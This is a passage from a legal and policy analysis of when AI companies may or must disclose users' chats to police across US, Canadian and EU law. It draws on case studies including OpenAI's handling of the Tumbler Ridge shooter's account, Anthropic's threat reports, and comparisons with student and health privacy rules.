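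Sending the chat through the FBI has drawbacks too. Someone there has to read it, agree that it is urgent and find the right police force abroad. The user's private messages also end up with an American agency that may have no other interest in them. If the user was only writing fiction, the company has brought a harmless person to the attention of two governments.

### What the CLOUD Act adds

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can serve their own orders directly on American companies. The order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be subject to review by a judge or another independent authority. It may not target Americans or people in the United States. If the order qualifies, section 2702(b)(9) lifts the ban on disclosing content.

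These agreements help police who already have a suspect, but not a company that wants to volunteer a chat, because the clause requires an order and the police cannot get one about a threat they have never heard of. For example, the United Kingdom has an agreement, but a company that discovers a planned attack in Manchester still needs another legal basis for telling the Manchester police what the user wrote. The agreements also do not cover the user in case C, whose plan is not a crime.

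### Names without messages

The definition of "governmental entity" has the opposite effect for account records, because the Act bans giving them to a governmental entity and the RCMP is not one. The company may therefore tell the RCMP the user's name, address and login times without an emergency or an order. It could tell the San Francisco police only in an emergency, under an order or with the user's consent. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts that American companies may answer foreign requests for subscriber information directly.

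So in case A, the company could give the RCMP the user's name and address but could not read out or paraphrase the threat. It could send the threat to the FBI at the same time. Canadian officers would know whom to visit but would not learn why until the FBI called them.

### A Canadian user under both laws

An American company with a Canadian user can safely do only what both countries allow. American law steers the company towards reporting case A to the FBI, but PIPEDA's crime clause permits a report to a "government institution". The Act does not define that term, which plainly includes the RCMP but may not include the FBI. The company could instead use PIPEDA's emergency clause, on the view that the FBI needs the chat in order to pass it on, but it would then have to notify the user in writing without delay.

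The conflict is worse in case C. Canadian law lets the company call the user's sister or a crisis team in Vancouver, but American law bars it from sharing the messages with either of them without the user's consent. The company may share the messages with the FBI, though that is an odd agency to contact first about a suicidal person in another country. It could also give the crisis team just a name and address and ask the team to check on the user, which might be enough.

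The emergency exception stops applying once the danger has passed. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about the refusal when she announced the province's lawsuit against OpenAI in California. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a company covered by the Act could justify such a refusal because the attack was over by then and a Canadian province is not a governmental entity under the Act.

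### Users of a European company

The GDPR restricts how OpenAI's Irish company transfers its users' personal data outside the European Economic Area. The restriction applies if the company reports a user in Lyon to the New York police for threatening someone there, but not if it reports a user to the German police. To make a restricted transfer, the company needs an EU decision that the recipient's country protects data adequately, approved safeguards, or an exception under Article 49. The EU's decision on Canada covers businesses subject to PIPEDA, not the police.

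Article 49 has an exception for protecting someone's life, but like the GDPR's emergency exception for health data, it applies only if the user is incapable of consenting, so read literally it does not cover case A. Another exception covers important public interests that EU or national law recognises. Preventing a murder should qualify, though the company would have to identify the law it relies on. Telling the Irish police or Europol and letting them contact New York would be safer, much as an American company would go through the FBI.

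### Impostors

Even when the law allows disclosure to a police force, the company has to make sure that the force sent the request. Emergency requests attract impostors because no judge reviews them and the company is under pressure to answer quickly. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to people posing as police. Chat logs would be more useful to a blackmailer or a stalker than any of these.

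The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were increasingly discussing and selling this kind of fraud. In March 2024 one criminal claimed to have access to government email accounts from more than 25 countries, though sellers have reason to exaggerate. The warning also describes how PayPal refused a false request about a supposed child trafficking investigation. It does not estimate how often companies are deceived, and companies may never discover some of the frauds that succeed.

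The emergency exception does not cover disclosure to an impostor, so a company that gives one a chat would have to rely on the Act's separate good-faith defence. The Fifth Circuit's ruling for Verizon may not help, because the detective in that case was real. After the FBI's warning, a company that did not try to confirm who was asking would have trouble showing that it acted reasonably.

Foreign requests are harder to check. A reviewer in San Francisco may not know what a police force in rural Hungary is called or what its documents look like. Hungary pointed out in its 2016 reply to the Council of Europe that companies would have to decide for themselves whether a request came from a foreign authority or "a swindler". It asked for a shared definition of an emergency and common guidance on verifying police.

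### Checks and the time they take

Companies usually begin by asking for an official email address. Apple's *Government / Law Enforcement Information Request*, a form for police, says that Apple will not process a request from any other kind of address. Anthropic asks for the agency's name and address, an official email address, and the name and phone number of a contact person. These checks stop careless impostors, but the FBI's warning shows that a message from a genuine government address may not come from an officer.

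The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly comes from. They should also check that its legal references fit the country, since foreign police are unlikely to cite American statutes as their own. Calling the agency is a good check if the company finds the number independently. This may take five minutes in a large city, but much longer if the police station is closed for the night or nobody there speaks the reviewer's language.

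No company appears to publish how long its checks take. A check that takes several hours weakens the case for skipping a warrant, because police can sometimes get one just as quickly. OpenAI receives only about one emergency request a week, so it can presumably call back every time. It turned down most of the requests it received in late 2025, but it has not said whether the reason was doubt about the officers, doubt about the emergencies or something else.

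A portal that verifies officers when they register can do much of this work before an emergency. OpenAI requires police to submit all requests through Kodex, an outside service. However, an officer who has never registered may lose time during an emergency, and a criminal who took over a registered account would look more trustworthy than one who sent an email.

Digital signatures would be another check. An agency would sign each request with a secret key, and the company would use the matching public key to confirm that the agency had signed it and nobody had altered it since. In 2021 three US senators proposed a bill to help courts sign their orders this way. An emergency request has no court order to sign, so every police force would need its own key. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies, many of them very small.

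A single contact point in each country would be simpler. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, companies receive orders under CLOUD Act agreements only from one designated authority in each country, so they have one foreign sender to recognise instead of hundreds. The FBI's legal attachés can do something similar in emergencies by vouching for police they know, which may make up for some of the delay of going through the FBI.

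None of these methods can show that an emergency is real. The Louisiana detective would have passed every identity check, as would the FBI agents who sent the exigent letters. The company still has to read the request and decide whether it describes a present danger.

### Which agency to call

A company that makes a referral avoids impostors because it chooses whom to call and can look up the number itself. But it may not know where the user is. An IP address gives only a rough location, and a user can disguise it. In case A, the user may live in one city and plan to attack someone in another. Dialling 911 from San Francisco reaches a dispatcher there, so the reviewer needs a direct number for the right police force.

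A national agency can solve part of this problem by finding the user and alerting the local police. It may also be slower, which matters especially when a suicidal user needs a visit within minutes. In Canada, the RCMP is both the national force and the local police in many small towns, but Toronto and Vancouver have their own forces.

The guidelines planned under Canada's Bill C-34 would help with this choice, but an American company that followed them and sent a user's messages to the RCMP could breach the Stored Communications Act unless the user had consented. The EU's duty to report threats to life, if it applies to chatbots, creates a more direct conflict for a small American company with no European subsidiary. The Stored Communications Act has no exception for duties under foreign law, so, read literally, it would require the company to send the chat to the FBI instead and hope that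 the European authorities accepted this as a report.

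## What AI companies have done with their discretion

In June 2025, OpenAI faced a choice much like case B. A Canadian user had written about gun violence for several days, and American law would have let the company send the chats to the FBI if it honestly believed someone was in danger. OpenAI banned the user but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user carried out a mass shooting. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported users to the police for messages ranging from a detailed murder plan to an angry joke.

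### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI's software detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time. O'Leary did not mention any legal obstacle.

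O'Leary did not mention disagreement among the staff either. The Wall Street Journal reported that the posts had alarmed employees, who struggled over whether to alert the police, according to *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, a Global News story republished by the radio station Q107.

Press accounts differ on what the user wrote. The Journal's sources described "scenarios involving gun violence". Wilkins wrote that the shooter had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, and The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* mentions "detailed plans of the crime". The reviewers made a bad mistake, even under the old test, if the user wrote detailed plans. But if the chats contained only scenarios, they applied the test correctly and the test itself was flawed. OpenAI later refused to give the chats to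 British Columbia, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked the nearby school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people. At the school she killed a teaching assistant and five students aged 12 to 13, according to Newswav's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. She killed eight people in total, and also killed herself. Q107 reported 25 wounded, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported "about 25".

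Police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier contacts over her mental health, which OpenAI presumably did not know. A referral would have let officers read the messages alongside their own files, which is probably the best reason to think one might have helped. Whether it would have is far from certain, because the attack was eight months away and officers would still have needed legal grounds to do more than talk to her.

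The day after the shooting, OpenAI officials met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening the company's first Canadian office. They had arranged the meeting weeks earlier and, according to the province, said nothing about the account. They may not have known about it. On 12 February, eight months after its staff had debated calling the Canadian police, OpenAI asked the province for contact details for the RCMP, apparently because it still had none.

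The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. After Van Rootselaar's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and told the police about that account too.

### What OpenAI changed

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. BetaKit reported that they were disappointed that OpenAI presented no substantial new safety measures. O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

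According to the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". Reviewers could now refer a user if there "may be potential risk of imminent violence", even if the user had not discussed a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

The letter's dates are vague, but O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. OpenAI may therefore have had a rule that covered Van Rootselaar's account while there was still time to report it. To find the account, OpenAI would have had to review old bans, and O'Leary did not mention any such review.

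The new criteria keep the word "imminent", but reviewers now need only a possible risk, where they used to need signs of planning. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so if her messages from June 2025 qualify, it is hard to see what the imminence requirement still excludes. In practice, OpenAI has moved closer to the American statute, which requires only "danger", and further from Canada's privacy law, PIPEDA, whose crime clause covers a planned crime only if it is "about to be" committed. The Canadian ministers were in effect pressing for a referral that PIPEDA did not clearly allow.

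Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, defended the imminence requirement to Global News, arguing that a lower threshold would stigmatise harmless people, but she accepted that OpenAI's threshold may have been too high in this case. Michael Geist told BetaKit that the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable" and that the bigger problem was how little companies explained about their standards. Neither had seen the chats. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece, calls for OpenAI to abandon the "imminent and credible" test. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not reported the account.

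In August 2025, six months before the shooting, OpenAI disclosed that a small team reviewed chats from users who seemed to be planning to harm others and could pass those chats to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction to OpenAI reporting anyone at all.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how alarming a chat must be before the software flags it. The contacts should save time, but the emergency exception in American law still does not appear to let OpenAI send a user's messages to the RCMP.

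### Two arrests in Florida

The best-documented OpenAI referral of 2026 concerns a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida. In March he told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend "by the end of this month". According to The Asia Business Daily, he said he would wait for her outside her gym with flowers, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. He was also calling and texting her repeatedly.

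OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, an automated system both detected and reported the threat. But an AI program wrote that summary, and under OpenAI's stated policy, a person decides whether to report a threat. It is unclear from the coverage how much of the conversation the FBI received.

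The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. He avoided prison and a felony record but got eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring and a ban on contacting his ex-girlfriend. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the stalking was real, so the referral was useful even if the murder plan was a fantasy. The case is a weak test of OpenAI's new criteria because he had given a target, a method and a deadline, so the old criteria should have caught him too.

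Anthropic's report of the woman who threatened a sheriff's office, described earlier, led to the other arrest. Using dates from the arrest report, *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 September the woman told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and that the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that she called it a "last chance". Anthropic has not commented on the case, so the account of how its software and reviewers caught the messages comes from what investigators wrote.

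A threat against a named target from someone who says she has just bought a gun falls easily within the American emergency exception. Convicting her may be harder. On 30 September, prosecutors charged her with a second-degree felony under a Florida law on written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism, which requires that she sent the threat in a way that let another person see it. If she used Claude as a diary, as the sheriff said, Anthropic's reviewers were the only people likely to see her messages. The court set her arraignment for 2 November, and the case appears to be unresolved.

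### Threats against Anthropic itself

Anthropic has also reported people who threatened the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) describes police records of these reports, which The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained. Anthropic went to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026 over threats to its executives and employees. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with its customer support service. In each of those five cases, the company gave the police identifying details, such as the user's name, email address, phone number or billing address.

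In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and told the police the threat was credible, but noted that the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still uses Claude.

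On 29 July a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic contacted the police the next day. Its analyst told the police that the offices were closed that week and that he did not consider the threat credible because nothing had happened.

In August a user claimed that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The employee who spoke to the police wanted a record of the threat but was not worried about his own safety. The user told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed.

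The emergency exception fits the Oklahoma case well but the July case badly. It requires an honest belief that someone is in danger, and if an analyst tells the police that a threat is not credible, the user's lawyer can use that statement as strong evidence that the company had no such belief. In the July case, Anthropic could also argue that it was protecting its own "rights or property", which the Stored Communications Act permits a provider to do by disclosing chats. A bomb threat against the provider's offices fits those words, but a threat to shoot Amodei fits them less well.

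Anthropic seems to have been inconsistent about sharing the user's exact messages. The July police report quotes him word for word. In August, according to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. Withholding the exact words did little to protect the user's privacy, since Anthropic had already told the police what he had said and the Act treats a description of a message as content. Without the exact words, officers had a harder time judging whether he was joking.

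Anthropic is also judging threats against itself. Some caution is understandable, and its security staff may know things that the chat does not reveal. The company has told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and it was already tracking several of the people it reported. But the San Francisco records do not indicate whether Anthropic would report an equally doubtful threat against a stranger.

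A South Korean case shows that a company's disclosure can lead to a home search over a threat that may not have been serious. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that a man in his 40s, frustrated with Claude's answers, threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent the messages and his user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced his IP address and searched his apartment in Namyangju, near Seoul, on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous, and he told them he had been swearing at the chatbot "as a joke".

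It took eight days for Anthropic's warning, sent through the FBI, to lead authorities to the man's home. Moon reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, so most of the delay presumably came later. Perhaps nobody hurried because the man was in Namyangju and could hardly have bombed a building in California that day. The same delay could have been disastrous if he had threatened a neighbour.

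The police told AFP that they had closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). A day earlier, Moon had reported that officers were still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot, rather than posted publicly, could be a crime. A similar question arose in the Florida sheriff's case.

### The companies' policies and the law

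OpenAI applies a stricter test when it contacts the police on its own initiative than when it answers their emergency requests. For emergency requests, it closely follows the American statute, so it must believe in good faith that an emergency has put someone at risk of death or serious physical injury. To refer a user to the police itself, it also requires that the risk be imminent, credible and to other people. The police could therefore get a suicidal user's chats by asking for them, even though OpenAI would not have volunteered them.

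The wording of the referral test has also changed. In February 2026, OpenAI described it to BetaKit as a risk of "serious physical harm to others". By April, OpenAI's safety policy referred only to "harm to others". The shorter version might cover more cases, such as kidnapping without injury, or OpenAI might not have intended a change in meaning.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, is broader. It allows disclosure to law enforcement when the company believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its separate policy on government requests is narrower and, according to Tech Times UK, requires an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. Neither policy sets out a test for when a reviewer should call the police. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic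 Can* that the policies explain what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold.

Google and Meta rely mostly on company-wide policies that they wrote before they had chatbots. Google's policy on government requests lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and lists school shootings and suicide prevention among its examples. Meta's rules for its social networks provide for working with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. It is much less clear how either company applies these policies to a worrying chat with Gemini or Meta AI.

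| | Test for disclosure | Who may be told | Suicide risk | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | American government bodies | Covered | Not required |
| OpenAI, referrals | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Law enforcement | Not referred as of August 2025, with a later exception for minors | No stated rule for referrals |
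| OpenAI, emergency requests | Close to the US exception | Law enforcement and government agencies | Covered | Normally given, but delayed if it could endanger someone |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or property | Law enforcement, other authorities and third parties | Covered by "any person" | Given for government requests, except in emergencies or where the law forbids it |
| Google | Reasonable belief that it can prevent death or serious physical harm | Government agencies | A listed example | Normally given, but delayed in emergencies |
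| Meta | Genuine risk of physical harm or direct threat to public safety | Police and emergency services | Emergency services in serious cases | Normally given, but delayed in emergencies |

OpenAI's policy allows referrals in fewer cases than American law allows disclosure, because it requires the danger to be imminent and excludes adults who endanger only themselves. The imminence requirement matters less since OpenAI relaxed its criteria. The exclusion still applies in case C, where, under the policy announced in August 2025, OpenAI would show the suicidal user a crisis line and tell nobody. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* says that under the policy such cases do not go to the police "automatically", which sounds more flexible than OpenAI's own statement.

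OpenAI soon adopted a different rule for users under 18. In September 2025 Altman announced that if one of them had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Contacting parents first is sensible, but the emergency exception does not let the company tell them what the teenager wrote.

Meta has taken nearly the opposite approach to adults. In 2017 it began scanning Facebook posts for signs of suicide risk and contacting local emergency services in serious cases, though it left out users in the European Union. Acting on a public post is easier to justify than acting on a private chat, but OpenAI is clearly choosing not to report suicidal adults.

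Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than the emergency exception because it also covers harm to property and allows disclosure to third parties. The policy does not widen the exception, so its broader terms help Anthropic only if a judge accepts the policy as the user's consent or finds that the Act does not cover chatbots.

The companies' promises to notify users mostly concern government requests. Anthropic withholds notice in emergencies involving an "imminent risk of serious harm", and none of the four companies clearly promises to tell users about referrals it makes on its own initiative. The man in Namyangju seems to have found out when the police arrived. If the police decide not to visit, a user may never find out, unless a law such as PIPEDA requires the company to write to them.

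### What the figures leave out

OpenAI's transparency reports show how quickly demand for chat data has grown. The table combines three of its half-yearly reports.

| Requests from governments to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests (about 83%) and 146 of 224 requests for records (about 65%), but only one of ten emergency requests. A year earlier, it had granted the only emergency request it received. Eleven requests are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not suggest that the company hands over chats whenever an officer claims a life is in danger.

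OpenAI makes far more referrals to the police than it receives emergency requests from them. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, compared with 28 emergency requests received in the previous six months. Per month, that is roughly fourteen times as many referrals as requests. When OpenAI gives police data because someone may be in danger, it is therefore usually acting on its own initiative. The public knows less about these referrals than about OpenAI's answers to government requests.

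OpenAI's single quarterly total does not show how many cases its reviewers considered and rejected, how long they took, how much of each chat they sent, or how many of the 200 users turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's reports on government requests leave out all five chat-based reports to the San Francisco police. The public learned of those five only because a newspaper obtained the records.

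The cases that reviewers chose not to refer matter most for judging a company's referral threshold, but even Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to report them. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Global News that he wanted to know how many people chatbot and social media companies had banned for threatening to hurt themselves or others, and whether anyone had followed up. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing OpenAI in California alleges that its reviewers restored her stalker's account a day after the company had shut it down, although his chats named people he was targeting. OpenAI's published figures would not include such a decision.

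## Whether unclear law leads companies to stay silent

A company that decides against a referral rarely has to disclose or explain that decision. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some commentators suggested that vague privacy law had made it safer for companies to stay silent. *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, by Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, makes this argument most directly. Bélisle-Pipon thinks the emergency clause in Canada's privacy law suits clear-cut crises, while a chat gives a company only hints of what someone might do. The paper argues that "uncertainty favours inaction" for a foreign company facing that ambiguity.

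The argument is that privacy statutes use vague words such as "emergency" and can make a company liable for disclosing a chat but not for withholding one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise silence whenever a case is unclear, and chats like the one in case B are nearly always unclear.

Fear of a lawsuit briefly stopped the website operator in the Justice Department's 2005 example from disclosing information. The operator apparently did not know that an emergency exception existed, which is a different problem from finding the exception vague.

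### What each choice costs

A company that cared only about its own costs would refer a user when

L + T < h × k × S

Here L is the expected legal cost of the referral, and T is whatever else the company would lose by making it, such as staff time and customers' trust. On the other side, h is the chance that the user will hurt someone and that a referral would have prevented it, k is the chance that outsiders will learn what the company knew, and S is what the company would lose if they did.

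Vague wording raises L. But if S is zero, the company never refers anyone, however clear the exception is, because a referral always has some downside for the company and silence has none. Vagueness therefore matters only to a company that already has some reason to make referrals, such as concern for victims or for its own reputation.

| Cost to the company | Before 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
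| Legal cost of a wrongful referral | US: damages from $1,000 per user, with a good-faith defence. Canada: a complaint and possible damages. EU: fines of up to 4% of revenue | The same, though Canada's Bill C-36 would add large fines |
| Lost trust | Users were angry when OpenAI revealed in August 2025 that it could report them | Some users still object, but ministers and victims' families now demand referrals |
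| Legal cost of silence | Few lawsuits and no settled duty to warn | Dozens of lawsuits and still no settled duty to warn |
| Bad publicity after an attack | Unlikely, since outsiders seldom learned what a company had seen | Severe, as OpenAI found after Tumbler Ridge |

The largest change is in the legal risk of staying silent. OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, before it faced its first wrongful death suit. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide filed that suit in August 2025, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

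An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a referral costs the company $2,000 on average, including $500 of legal risk, and one in 20,000 users like the one in case B will kill someone whom a referral would have saved. If half of those cases become public, referring such users saves the company money only if it expects to lose more than $80 million each time a case becomes public. If vaguer wording doubled the legal risk, that figure would rise to $100 million. Under either wording, a company that expected only a week of bad press would stay silent, while one that expected dozens of lawsuits after a single shooting might refer.

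### Whether the law was the obstacle

The rival explanation is that the law already allowed companies to disclose, but their own thresholds, staffing or concern for users kept them silent. OpenAI's policies fit this explanation better, because on two points they were stricter than a fairly clear statute. Congress removed the word "immediate" from the exception for content in 2002, yet OpenAI required imminent planning in 2025. The exception also covers suicide, but OpenAI chose not to refer suicidal users, citing their privacy.

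OpenAI loosened its threshold in early 2026 although neither the American nor the Canadian statute had changed. If legal doubt had forced the old threshold on the company, the new one should have been too risky to adopt. This weakens one plausible defense of the vagueness argument, that a company with users in many countries needs one threshold that is lawful everywhere. On that view, a careful lawyer might require imminence worldwide because PIPEDA's crime clause says "about to be committed".

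Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CKOM that if Canada set a baseline for reporting, "the chances are it's not going to differ very much" from OpenAI's policy at the time. She also thinks police should investigate real safety concerns even when no attack is imminent. Her objection is therefore to OpenAI's threshold for reporting, which a clear law could also adopt.

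Understaffing probably explains some cases in which a company stays silent and the public never finds out. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Clearer law would not lead a company to report a chat that no employee has read. But understaffing does not explain OpenAI's silence in the Tumbler Ridge case, because roughly a dozen employees knew about the account.

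### What the Tumbler Ridge record supports

In its February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI cited its own threshold and did not mention any legal obstacle. It had a motive to name one, since blaming a vague Canadian statute would have shifted some of the criticism to the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues in its defence that no law required it to warn the police. That is different from claiming that a law stopped it, an argument OpenAI might have made because the American exception does not appear to cover the Canadian police.

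The people suing OpenAI give a third explanation. Edelson PC's complaints allege that a specialist safety team found a credible and specific threat to real people and urged managers to notify the RCMP, but the managers overruled it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that later suits blame the company's global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. OpenAI denies this. If the allegations are true, the reviewers thought the account met even the old threshold, so neither the threshold nor the law explains the decision, though concern for the company's image might.

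The public record does not rule out that a lawyer told OpenAI's managers that calling the RCMP would be risky. The litigation may not reveal any such advice, because communications between a company and its lawyers are usually privileged. OpenAI could choose to disclose the advice, but would presumably do so only if it helped its defence.

The chat logs may at least show what the user wrote. On 3 December 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all the ChatGPT conversations quoted in the court papers. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons. The complete logs remained sealed while the two sides negotiated over them.

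OpenAI had argued, among other things, that the Stored Communications Act required secrecy. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not consent to the disclosure itself. This appears to be the closest an American court has come to deciding whether the Act covers chatbots. But the finding rests on OpenAI's failure to prove its point in a dispute about sealing documents, so another judge could rule differently on a fuller argument. For now, the finding slightly lowers the legal risk of a referral.

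### Virginia Tech and the student-records rule

American universities provide better evidence that confusing privacy law can keep people quiet. On 16 April 2007, a student at Virginia Tech shot and killed 32 people. Teachers, counsellors, campus police and administrators each knew of worrying incidents, but the Virginia Tech Review Panel (2007), appointed by the state's governor, found that nobody had connected them. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, notes that the panel traced this failure to inconsistent readings of privacy laws and university policies. Officials believed the law barred them from talking to one another or to the student's parents, but it left them considerable room to do so.

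The main law was the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the Act stops schools from releasing education records without written consent, with some exceptions. FERPA covers only records, so a teacher who found a student frightening could always have told someone.

Fear of lawsuits cannot explain much of this silence. The Supreme Court had held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA, and the main penalty for a school is the loss of federal funding. Apparently, people can stay silent because the rules confuse them, even when they would risk little by speaking.

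Two things weaken the comparison with AI companies. Officials who had to explain themselves after 32 deaths had a strong motive to blame the law. Also, a university has thousands of employees who rarely think about privacy statutes, while OpenAI's referrals come from a specialist team that can ask a lawyer.

In December 2008 the US Department of Education rewrote the emergency exception in the FERPA regulations. Schools could already disclose records in an emergency to protect someone's health or safety, but the old rule required a strict reading of that exception. The new rule dropped that requirement and lets a school consider all the circumstances. If the school finds an "articulable and significant threat", it may tell anyone, including the student's parents, who needs the information to protect people. The school must record what the threat was and whom it told. If the decision had a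 "rational basis" in what the school knew at the time, the department will not substitute its own judgement for the school's.

That last promise protects an honest mistake more clearly than the SCA does. The word "articulable" is also practical, because it requires staff to state what worries them. A reviewer could apply the same test to case B by listing the messages that point to an attack and checking whether they support more than unease.

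Yet the confusion continued under the new wording. Education Week (2018) reported that a federal commission on school safety, led by Education Secretary Betsy DeVos, still wanted the department to clarify how schools may use the emergency provisions, ten years after the department rewrote them. Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) describes a nationwide survey by Richard Rainsberger, a former university registrar, that found university officials were confused about FERPA. The survey mostly concerned public records rather than emergencies, so it shows only that the Act as a whole remains hard to apply.

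Besides addressing wording, the Virginia panel recommended more privacy-law training for school staff at all levels, according to Klein (2007) in *Role of Privacy Laws Scrutinized in Report on Va. Tech Tragedy*.

### A presumption of good faith for doctors

The US health-privacy rule goes further in protecting people who disclose. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a doctor or hospital may share patient information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public. They may tell anyone reasonably able to reduce the threat, including its target. The SCA's emergency exception does not allow an AI company to warn the target.

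The rule presumes that the doctor acted in good faith if the belief rests on the doctor's own knowledge, or on a credible statement from someone who appears to have knowledge or authority. Anyone who challenges the disclosure has to overcome that presumption. The SCA has no such presumption, so a company that relies on its emergency exception may have to prove that it acted in good faith.

Most doctors had had this presumption since 2003, when the rule took effect for them, but it did not make doctors confident. NBC News' *Privacy laws confusing, Va. Tech report says* describes a June 2007 federal report that found schools, doctors and police often kept quiet about potentially dangerous students because they could not work out overlapping privacy laws. Some of those doctors may never have heard of the presumption, while others may have known the rule but worried about state law, which can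 be stricter.

No published study appears to have measured whether schools or doctors shared more warnings after any of these rules changed. The effect of Australia's removal of "imminent" from its exceptions also appears to be unstudied. These effects are hard to measure because institutions seldom record the warnings they decided not to give.

A simpler test could be to compare how often AI companies refer users to authorities in Canada and the United States. American law protects a company that honestly and reasonably mistakes a chat for an emergency, while PIPEDA does not clearly do so. If legal uncertainty discourages companies from reporting users, OpenAI should refer fewer users per million in Canada than in the United States, after adjusting for differences in violence between the two countries. OpenAI publishes no figures by country, but the safety plans that Bill C-34 would require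 could help provide them.

### Lawsuits over silence

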